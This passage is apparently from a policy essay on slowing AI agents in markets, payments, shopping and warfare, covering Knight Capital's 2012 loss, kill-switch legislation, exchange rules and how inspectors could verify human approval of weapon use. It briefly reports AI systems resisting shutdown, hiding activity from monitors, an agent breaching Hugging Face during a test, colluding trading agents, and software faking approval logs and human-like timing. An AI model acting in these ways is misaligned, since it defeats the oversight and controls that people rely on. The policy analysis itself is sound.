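Much other software has no such team behind it. When Anthropic announced the programme, developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws that the model had found. That figure shows the size of the task at the start, not how well developers used the months that followed. But the model could find flaws far faster than people could check and repair them.

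Volunteers were already struggling with this kind of queue. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data transfer program used by a vast number of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because false reports written with AI were taking up too much of their time. A stronger model produces more genuine reports, but a person who spends 233 seconds checking each one can get through only about 120 in an eight-hour day, which leaves no time to write fixes.

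A longer head start would help such maintainers, as well as hospitals and power companies that install updates by hand. However, it would also leave everyone outside the programme without the best tools for longer, and attackers could use another developer's model to find the same flaws in the meantime.

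## Halts and delays for AI agents in finance and commerce

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech titled *Agents of change* to central bankers in Sintra, Portugal. She asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches (controls that shut a system off at once) to "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

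She is concerned about herding. If many firms' agents react to the same trigger in the same way, they may sell together and make a fall in prices worse. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding.

Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to Breeden. Most shoppers who use AI also use it only for recommendations and make the payment themselves. But technology companies, payment system operators and shops are working to automate the payment. Breeden said that regulators had not written their rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a person to oversee everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic".

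The Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026). In January, Members of Parliament called this a "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank rejected that description in April and pointed to its tests for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

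Since the speech, the Bank has issued more warnings but no rule. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, thinks trading agents could also collude. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

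The effect of a halt would depend on whether it stopped everyone or only the AI models. A halt for everyone would work like existing ones, giving people a few minutes to think on the rare days it was triggered. A halt for AI models alone would let people keep trading while the autonomous models waited. European rules already require trading firms to give each algorithm a code and include it in their order records, so an exchange might be able to tell which orders to stop. But a firm could get round the halt by having an employee click to confirm each order.

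### Limits that automated traders already face

The SEC's market access rule has required American brokers to check automated orders since 2011. Before then, some brokers let fast trading firms send unchecked orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, a practice the rule banned. A broker's systems must now reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit or the broker past a preset limit on its own capital. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones.

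Software runs these checks in microseconds, before the order reaches the exchange. The broker must control the limits itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year.

The American rule doesn't mention kill switches, although many firms have them. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall argued in 2024 that every trading algorithm needs internal limits and human oversight with a kill switch, and that the manager should be accountable for any harm.

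An order that passes the checks goes through almost as fast as before. The rule removed a small advantage that some fast firms had over others, but it did little to narrow the gap between those firms and a person who takes a minute to decide.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC described the incident in an October 2013 order against the firm.

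Knight had written new software for its order router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician installed it on seven of the eight servers but missed one. The new software used a signal that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it filled the customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count, so when the market opened at 9:30 am, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop.

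Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the firm had no set procedure for disconnecting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

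Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

The table spreads the trades and the loss evenly over 45 minutes to show roughly what each kind of response would have cost. The real loss was less even, and part of it came afterwards, when Knight had to get rid of the shares.

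| Response | Time | Shares traded | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million on the position | 0.8 seconds | 120,000 | $0.1 million |
| Hurried approval | 8 seconds | 1.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Ordinary decision | 60 seconds | 8.8 million | $10 million |
| Careful check | 233 seconds | 34 million | $40 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | 397 million | $460 million |

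The failure in the first row happened at Knight. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The market access rule was already in force, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight.

A person with a well-placed off switch could have saved most of the money, even after taking a minute to decide. The engineers took so long because they were trying to understand the problem before stopping the machine. It is usually better to stop a runaway machine first, provided that stopping is safe.

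### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would apply a similar idea to the AI models themselves. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down.

The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A trading firm that built a model and used it only internally would therefore be exempt, however fast the model traded.

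The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already happened and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include an AI system resisting being shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage by doing something its operator did not intend. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, 480 times as long as Knight's 45 minutes. A company could appeal an order but would have to obey it in the meantime, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

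The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power to order a slowdown or a shutdown. The bill's list of emergency actions doesn't include slowing a model, although the department must consider slowing when it writes the detailed rules. The secretary could probably still order a slowdown, because the list is not exhaustive and an order only has to be "proportionate".

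Slowing a model down would somewhat narrow the gap between people and agents, even though that isn't the purpose. Suppose one firm's agent takes six seconds per step, while another firm uses the same model only for advice, and a person there then needs 60 seconds to decide. The agent makes 66/6 = 11 moves for each of the person's. If the government halves the model's speed, both firms wait six seconds longer and the ratio falls to 72/12 = 6. At a tenth of the normal speed, it falls to 120/60 = 2. A complete shutdown would hurt the firm with the agent more, because the other firm still has people who can work without advice. Either firm could avoid a slowdown or shutdown by switching to another company's model.

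Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, whose definition of an incident excludes what happens in structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that breach began during an internal test.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, since elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's attempt to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

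### Holding a suspicious payment

Some delays already in law are meant to give ordinary people time to think. British bank transfers usually arrive within seconds, though banks normally have until the end of the next business day to complete them. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone tricked the customer into making it. The bank has to find those grounds by the normal deadline, tell the customer about the delay, and cover any resulting interest or charges. Banks have a reason to use this power because they usually have to refund customers tricked in this way, up to £85,000.

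The 72-hour hold still works if the fraudster is an AI agent. The agent can't shorten it, however quickly it writes or talks, so the customer has time to ring the bank or ask a relative. But the agent can spend those three days reassuring the customer, and do the same with thousands of others at once. It can also ask for several small payments that don't look suspicious.

The bank's staff may then become the bottleneck. If 20 employees each take half an hour to examine a held payment, they can get through 320 in an eight-hour day, or 960 before the first hold expires. If agents increase the number of suspicious payments to 3,200 a day, staff can't examine most of them, and the bank has to refuse the rest, let them through, or leave the decision to software.

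The problem is harder if the customer has an agent too. A fraudster might deceive the agent without the customer seeing the request, and the customer would then first hear of it when the bank called. That would make the hold even more useful, but it's less clear who should bear the loss. Breeden listed consent and liability among the main unsettled questions about payments by agents, and the British Treasury plans to consult on how to regulate these payments.

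### Cooling-off rights

A British consumer who buys something online can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving it, without giving a reason. The European Union has the same period, and since June 2026 it has required online sellers to provide a cancellation button. In the United States, the federal rule does not cover online shopping. It gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or at a temporary location such as a hotel room.

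These rights apply whether a person or an AI agent handled the sale for the shop, because the contract is with the business. A shop's agent might talk a customer into an expensive coat in seconds, but the customer still has two weeks to reconsider. The right also helps customers when software keeps changing prices. If a customer buys the coat for £120 on Monday and the price drops to £90 on Thursday, they can buy it again at the lower price and return the first one, though they may have to pay the postage.

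The exceptions matter more as people delegate their shopping. Breeden imagined asking an agent to "book my holiday", "refill my fridge" or "refresh my wardrobe". In Britain, the right to cancel would cover most of the clothes, but it excludes food that spoils quickly and travel or accommodation booked for particular dates. Someone whose agent booked the wrong week in Portugal would have to rely on the hotel's cancellation terms. Businesses don't have the right, so a small company that relies on AI only for advice can't use it to undo a purchase from an autonomous supplier.

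Agents could also make the right to return purchases expensive for sellers. A person might order two sizes of a shirt and return one, while an agent could order twenty shirts and return nineteen with no effort from its owner. Shops might respond by raising prices or charging for returns, which would also affect people who shop without an agent.

Cooling-off rights help people who bought too quickly, but a buyer who uses AI only for advice may be too slow when competing with agents, since someone else's agent may buy the item before they decide.

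### Supervision at an agent's speed

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares AI agents to human agents such as brokers and employees. Economists and lawyers have long studied how to keep human agents loyal, mainly by paying for good results, monitoring behavior and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that these methods may fail for AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website, and asks whether and how often the agent should seek the user's consent along the way.

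Careful human monitoring is too slow. If an AI agent makes 1,000 small trades a day, a person who spends 233 seconds on each needs about 65 hours to check one day's trades.

Punishment is also slow. More than 14 months passed between Knight's trading accident and the SEC's $12 million fine. By then, Knight had needed a $400 million rescue and had merged with a rival. The fine may have warned other firms, but the accident had already cost Knight almost forty times as much.

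The obvious reply is to automate the controls too. Tsipursky (2026) writes in *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster* that a human supervisor cannot control an autonomous system without technical means of interrupting it. This is a consultant's opinion, but Knight's unconnected limit is good evidence for it. Kolt's remedy is compatible with this view, since he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable for them.

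Automatic controls work best when software can recognise the danger from a number, such as the size of a position. They are much less useful against the collusion that Hall worries about, because each order may look normal. Limits on individual firms can also fail to stop herding. If 50 firms each sell $100 million at once, all within their limits, the total is $5 billion, more than the futures sale that helped set off the flash crash of 2010. A regulator would have to watch the whole market to notice.

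Kill switches can cause herding if falling prices trip many of them at once. Many firms' systems paused in a similar way in 2010. Firms should therefore test how their switches interact, and the Bank's simulations could help.

### Accidents and contests

Suppose a website puts the last 100 tickets for a concert on sale at noon. Autonomous agents buy them all within a second, while a person is still reading an AI adviser's recommendation. None of the measures in this section would change who gets the tickets, because the agents have broken no trading limit, no AI system has gone out of control, the bank has no reason to suspect fraud, and the person has no purchase to cancel.

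These controls mainly limit accidents, fraud and regret. That helps advice-only actors, who may own the shares that a runaway program is selling. But the controls could also widen the gap in speed. Tsipursky argues that reliable brakes let companies move faster. If that is right, firms with good kill switches will hand more decisions to agents than they otherwise would.

A seller who wants people to have a fair chance can use something closer to a batch auction, accepting requests for a whole day and then drawing lots, as Wimbledon does for many of its tickets. A person who needs an hour to decide then has the same chance as an agent that needs a hundredth of a second, as long as each buyer can enter only once. The seller has to check identities to enforce that limit, because an agent could otherwise enter thousands of times under different names. Since 2016, American law has banned software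 that evades ticket limits, but a seller has little reason to look for it if the tickets sell out either way.

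## Who could enforce a speed limit against those who break it

A lottery for concert tickets gives people time to think only if the seller checks who has entered. Every speed limit likewise needs someone able and willing to refuse actions that come too early. Exchanges can refuse them but may not want to, and in war and in attacks on computer networks, nobody can.

### What gatekeepers can stop

Every order must cross the coil before it reaches IEX's matching system, so a trader can't break the limit, however fast its software is. IEX therefore doesn't have to trust its customers or catch them cheating. Other gatekeepers have less complete control.

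| Gatekeeper | What it can enforce | How an actor can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| IEX | A 350-microsecond delay on every order | Trade somewhere else |
| All American stock exchanges together | A halt in one share or in the whole market | Trade just before the halt |
| Correspondence chess server | A time limit for each player | Copy an engine's moves, which the server can't detect |
| British bank | A hold of up to 72 hours on a suspicious payment | Ask for small payments that don't look suspicious |
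| Ticket seller | A lottery with one entry per person | Enter under false names |

These gatekeepers can control when something happens, but they can't easily tell whether a person or a program decided on it, so a rule about timing is much easier to enforce than one that requires human approval.

An exchange can also enforce a delay only on its own market. After the flash crash, regulators made all exchanges halt trading in a share at the same time, but they have never imposed a common delay. Traders who disliked IEX's coil had 16 other American stock exchanges to choose from in June 2026, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). In January, about half of all share trading took place off exchanges, for example inside large trading firms.

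### The order protection rule

The American order protection rule of 2005, officially Rule 611, makes it harder to ignore a slow exchange. It requires exchanges and other trading venues to have procedures that prevent trades at a worse price than the best one displayed at any exchange.

Suppose a fund offers 100 shares on IEX at $50.00, and the next best offer is $50.01 on another exchange. If a buy order arrives at the other exchange, that exchange can't simply fill it at $50.01, but has to send it on or return it to the broker. The rule doesn't guarantee the fund a sale, because a private venue may fill the order at $50.00. But it sends many orders towards the best displayed price, and in practice most brokers need a way to reach every exchange, since any of them might have that price.

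One of the rule's nine exceptions lets a venue trade at any price that would have been acceptable at some point in the previous second, so the fund's offer is fully protected only after it has stood for a second. This hardly matters to people who leave their orders waiting for minutes.

An exchange can lose this protection if it delays access to its quotes. The rule covers only quotes that traders can reach immediately and automatically, although the SEC has tolerated very short delays such as IEX's since 2016. When Cboe EDGA proposed its four-millisecond delay, it planned to label the affected quotes as manual and give up their protection, according to Markets Media's *Everything Slow Is New Again*. The rule therefore favors delays too short for a person to use over longer ones.

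### The plan to repeal it

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule. It argues that the rule has helped too many exchanges survive, because brokers have to deal with every exchange, even those that attract little trading. It also thinks the rule is no longer necessary, since fast links now connect the markets and brokers already have a duty to seek the best available terms for their customers. The SEC estimates that repealing this rule and a related one would save firms $54 million to $77 million a year and cost them about $12 million to $13 million.

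Citadel Securities, which has twice gone to court over IEX's designs, wants to keep the rule. It told the SEC that repeal could hurt small investors and public exchanges, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. MEMX (2026), which runs a rival exchange, supports more competition but fears that repeal without other reforms would discourage traders from displaying quotes. Individual investors have sent the SEC a form letter, *Letter Type B*, which quotes the agency's warning that the firms handling small investors' orders might start to trade past better displayed prices.

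The public comment period closed in August. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reported in October that a senior SEC official thought repeal was likely in the first quarter of 2027. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) also gives early 2027. The rule is still in force.

### What repeal could mean for slowed exchanges

After repeal, the other exchange in the example could fill the order at $50.01 while the fund's cheaper offer went unfilled on IEX. The buyer's broker would still have to seek good terms, but it could decide that IEX's quotes were too slow or too likely to move to be worth pursuing. Critics already make this complaint. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter on the IEX Proposal for an Asymmetric Speed Bump* argued that protecting IEX's options quotes would force everyone else to "chase fleeting liquidity".

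If some brokers disconnected, the exchange would have fewer orders, and other brokers would have less reason to stay. The SEC accepts that small exchanges could shrink or close in this way. But it expects few brokers to leave existing exchanges, because most of the cost of connecting comes at the start and they have already paid it. For its cost estimate, the SEC assumes that five exchanges each lose four brokers and about $1.2 million a year in revenue. IEX is probably safer than the smallest exchanges, because it offers something different from its rivals. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation put IEX's share of American stock trading at about 2%, and IEX has since reported 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026.

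Some firms would prefer to keep the rule but stop it from protecting slowed exchanges. Quincy Data (2025) recommended protecting an exchange's quotes only if it handles at least about 2.5% of trading and has no speed bump. Quincy sells market data sent over fast microwave links, so it has an obvious interest in excluding slowed exchanges. IEX would meet the trading requirement with a share of 4.3% but not with 2%, and its coil would disqualify it either way.

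Repeal could also help slower exchanges. No exchange would have protected quotes, so one that matched orders every five minutes would lose nothing by being too slow to qualify for protection. The SEC believes the rule may have pushed exchanges towards the usual design, in which the earliest order at a given price trades first. Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, lists auctions among the designs that exchanges could try more freely after repeal. An advice-only investor might then have somewhere to trade at human pace. But the exchange would have to persuade brokers to wait for its auctions while continuous trading went on elsewhere, and the SEC would still have to approve its rules.

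The proposal covers only shares. Options exchanges have a separate agreement not to trade past one another's best prices, so IEX Options would keep its protection.

### Why exchanges may prefer fast trading

An exchange that is free to slow trading may not want to. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) models how exchanges make money. Competition keeps trading fees low because brokers can easily send orders to whichever exchange is cheapest, and exchanges earn their profits from selling speed instead. Budish and colleagues' 2019 draft gives two examples, direct data feeds and co-location, which is the right to keep a computer in the same building as the exchange's own.

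An exchange might, for example, earn $10 million a year from trading fees and $40 million from fast connections. If it adopted batch auctions and traders stopped paying for speed, it would need five times as much in trading fees to earn the same total. Better prices for investors might attract more trading, but rivals could copy the design and win the business back. Investors would still gain, but the exchange would have spent money to eliminate its main source of profit.

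IEX's history fits this theory, because a new exchange has no income from fast connections to lose. Eurex fits less well, since it is a large, established exchange that chose to add delays. But its delays are asymmetric, so market makers still have a reason to pay for speed. The theory is better at explaining why exchanges don't end the race than why some slow parts of it. If it is right, a regulator who wants batch auctions may have to require them.

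### Restraint without a gatekeeper

Armies can't rely on a gatekeeper to enforce a speed limit. In their paper for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown and his co-authors compare escalation between AI systems to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. A speed limit that nobody enforces creates the same dilemma.

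Suppose two rivals each choose between restraint, which means waiting for human decisions, and speed, which means letting machines act.

| | B is restrained | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is restrained** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is restrained, A gets 4 from speed and 3 from restraint. If B is fast, A gets 2 from speed and 1 from restraint. Speed is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. If they play once, both choose speed and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had chosen restraint.

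If they play repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep them restrained. Let d be the weight that each side gives to the next round compared with the present one. A d of 0.9 means that a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now. Suppose that a side which discovers a defection switches to speed permanently, and that discovery takes k rounds. A defector gets 4 in each of those rounds and 2 in every round afterwards. Restraint gives 3 in every round, so it is at least as good if

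3/(1 − d) ≥ 4(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + 2d^k/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

d^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.993 |

These conditions are less demanding than they may look. If a round lasts a month and discovery takes five months, a d of 0.87 means a government values a benefit a year from now at about a fifth of the same benefit today. Most governments are probably more patient than that, but the result also depends on assumptions that may not hold.

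The most important one is that the victim survives to retaliate. If a single surprise attack destroys the other side's forces, there are no later rounds in which to punish the attacker. Suppose the victim discovers a defection after one round, but there is a probability q that the defector has already won and will get 4 in every later round. Restraint then requires

d ≥ 1/(2(1 − q)).

When q is zero, d has to be at least 0.5, as before. When q is 0.25, d has to be at least 0.67. Once q reaches 0.5, d would have to be 1 or more, so if a defection has at least an even chance of winning the contest, the threat of retaliation won't deter any side that cares even slightly more about the present than the future.

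Most contests between trading firms are repeated, since losing one race for a stale quote costs very little. But a surprise attack on an army's command centres could be decisive, and so could a cyberattack that disables the systems a country would use to respond.

The game also assumes equal payoffs for the two sides, but an autonomous rival may expect to do well when everyone is fast. If mutual speed gives it p points instead of 2, it will stay restrained only if d^k is at least 1/(4 − p). That minimum is 0.67 when p is 2.5, and when p reaches 3 the rival gains nothing from the agreement. A speed limit is therefore hardest to negotiate when one side is much better at automation, which is also when the slower side most needs it.

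Retaliation also requires that the victim can act fast. An army that has only ever used AI for advice can't start acting at machine speed when it discovers a defection, so the defector keeps getting 4 and the victim keeps getting 1. To enforce the agreement this way, an advice-only army would have to keep autonomous weapons in reserve, and its rival might reasonably ask whether it was already using them.

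Permanent retaliation is dangerous if either side makes mistakes. With a 2% chance of a false alarm in each round, restraint would collapse after 50 rounds on average, even if neither side broke the limit. A temporary response would do less damage but would also deter less. Good inspections would help with both problems by revealing violations sooner and reducing false alarms.

### How could an inspector tell that a person decided?

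Inspectors can count missiles, but an advice-only weapon and an autonomous one may differ only in one software setting. The two look the same from outside and may fire the same shot.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed an answer in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would keep tamper-evident records to show that a person had controlled each use of force. Such a system could work as follows:

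1. When a weapon fires, its control system saves what the operator saw, what the operator did, and the time of each step.
2. Software calculates a hash of this record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
3. The army sends the hash to an international body straight away and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If another country later questions an attack, inspectors ask for the record, calculate its hash again and compare the two.

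The hashes reveal nothing useful about the army's sensors or tactics, so a government could send thousands of them without giving away secrets. It would have to show the full record only when inspectors asked about a particular attack.

A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the army sent the code, so the record could have been false from the start. A program could press the button and create a false log, or even a convincing video of an officer, before it calculated the hash. An army could also leave an attack out of its records, and inspectors would then need other evidence of it, such as satellite pictures or wreckage.

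The times in the record would be harder to fake without losing speed. An approval that arrives a hundredth of a second after the alert can't come from a person. Software could wait 60 seconds to look human, but it would then lose most of its speed advantage on that decision. It could still act faster overall by posing as many people. To approve 6,000 strikes an hour at one a minute each, it would have to pose as 100 officers, and inspectors could check whether those officers exist by asking to meet them.

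Even an accurate record can't show that the officer thought about the decision. The man who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would pass an inspection if inspectors checked only whether a human had approved each one. Records of timing would at least show how little time he took, but governments rarely publish such records.

A treaty could avoid some of these difficulties by setting a minimum interval between attacks, whoever decides on them. The army under attack could then use its own sensors to check compliance. But negotiators would have to define what counts as a single attack, and a commander might claim that a thousand drones launched together counted as one.

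### Chips and chemicals

Later proposals for checking AI systems focus on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to stop the development of AI that is far better than people at every mental task. Under the draft, countries would track specialised AI chips from the factory onward and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in monitored buildings. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Over time, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would take over some of the inspectors' work by reporting whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one.

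This approach relies on the fact that training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. Running a finished program in a drone takes far less computing power, so a country could obey every limit on training and still let its weapons fire without approval. The draft doesn't try to prevent that. Its on-chip mechanisms could perhaps be adapted to record approvals, but inspectors would have to trust the chips inside an enemy's weapons, and the enemy would have to trust that the mechanisms couldn't disable those weapons in a war.

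Brown and his co-authors cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. They also visit ordinary chemical factories, which is a useful precedent for technology with many peaceful uses.

Chemicals are easier to inspect than software, though. A stockpile takes up space, takes years to destroy and leaves traces that a laboratory can find. An army could quickly remove an approval step from its weapons' software, copy the new version to every weapon overnight and restore the old version before the next inspection.

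The chemical weapons treaty also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no country used that power in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing a rival is politically risky, even when inspectors are ready to go. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the organisation's own investigators concluded that it then used chemical weapons again. They needed years to establish who was responsible, which would be a very large k in the game above.

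### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen countries wanted to finish within a year.

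The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block them. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. During the week, Russia and the United States weakened the text, and by Thursday evening every important part of it was in dispute. Other countries gave up one phrase after another to win the two over. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and they were gone by 3:30.

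The final text of 21 November commits members to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but doesn't settle what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States can each veto any further step towards binding rules. Members may have written an instrument by 2028, the majority's original deadline, but they haven't agreed that it will be a protocol.

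Supporters of a treaty can now try elsewhere, as they did when talks under the same convention failed to ban landmines and cluster bombs. Groups of willing countries wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Those bans made the weapons less acceptable even to some countries that didn't sign. A speed limit is harder to accept without the major powers, because its members would have to restrain themselves against faster opponents. The treaty would also have to set a minimum time, since requiring human approval alone would not slow anyone much.

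### Restraint by one side or a few

A country can also slow its own decisions without a treaty if the delay would do it little harm, which may be true when enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. But when the fastest side wins everything, a country that slows down alone lets the other side win.

The same problem arises in AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition and use offers of security and access to AI, or sanctions if necessary, to persuade others to join. They accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

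A speed limit is also more practical in a small group. If each member has a 5% chance of defecting in a given year, independently of the others, an agreement between two countries has a 90% chance of surviving the year, compared with 36% for an agreement among 20. Two countries can also agree on inspections without giving everyone else a veto. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons without calling a conference. But a pact between two powers doesn't bind others who have drones or hackers.

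### Liability and shared infrastructure

Companies, unlike armies, are subject to courts. A court can't undo a trade that took a millisecond, but the prospect of a financial penalty may persuade a firm to keep to a limit. The penalty has to be large enough to offset the chance of not being caught. If a firm can make $10 million by breaking a speed limit and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $40 million to deter it. The law could make detection easier by requiring firms to keep approval records like the ones Gubrud and Altmann proposed, and by assuming that a machine acted alone if the firm can't produce them.

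Liability works badly against a firm that expects to gain enough to pay any fine, or one that would go bankrupt before paying. It works even worse against criminals abroad and foreign governments. Compensation can also be inadequate, because a small company that lost its customers to a rival's illegal agents might be awarded money in court but never get them back.

The remaining option is to turn the owners of shared systems into gatekeepers. The SEC's market access rule did this with brokers. The agency didn't have to find and supervise each trading firm, because firms could reach an exchange only through a broker. Payment networks, online shops and the companies that run AI models on their own computers are in a similar position. Each could make agents wait between purchases or limit how many actions a customer's agents take in an hour.

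A speed limit would have to apply to every route to the same goal. If one payment network slowed AI agents, shops and customers could use another. A firm can avoid a slow AI provider by running a downloadable model on its own machines. A limit at the point of sale is harder to avoid, because everyone who wants a particular concert ticket has to get it from whoever is selling it. The internet as a whole has no single point where a limit would apply to everyone. A network's owner can slow the traffic that enters it, but can't slow an attacker who is already inside or who is preparing the next attack on computers elsewhere.

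Owners of shared systems may have the same conflict of interest as exchanges that sell fast connections. A company that charges for each action an agent takes loses money whenever it makes the agent wait. It may also sell faster access to customers who want to get ahead of others, unless a regulator forbids it.
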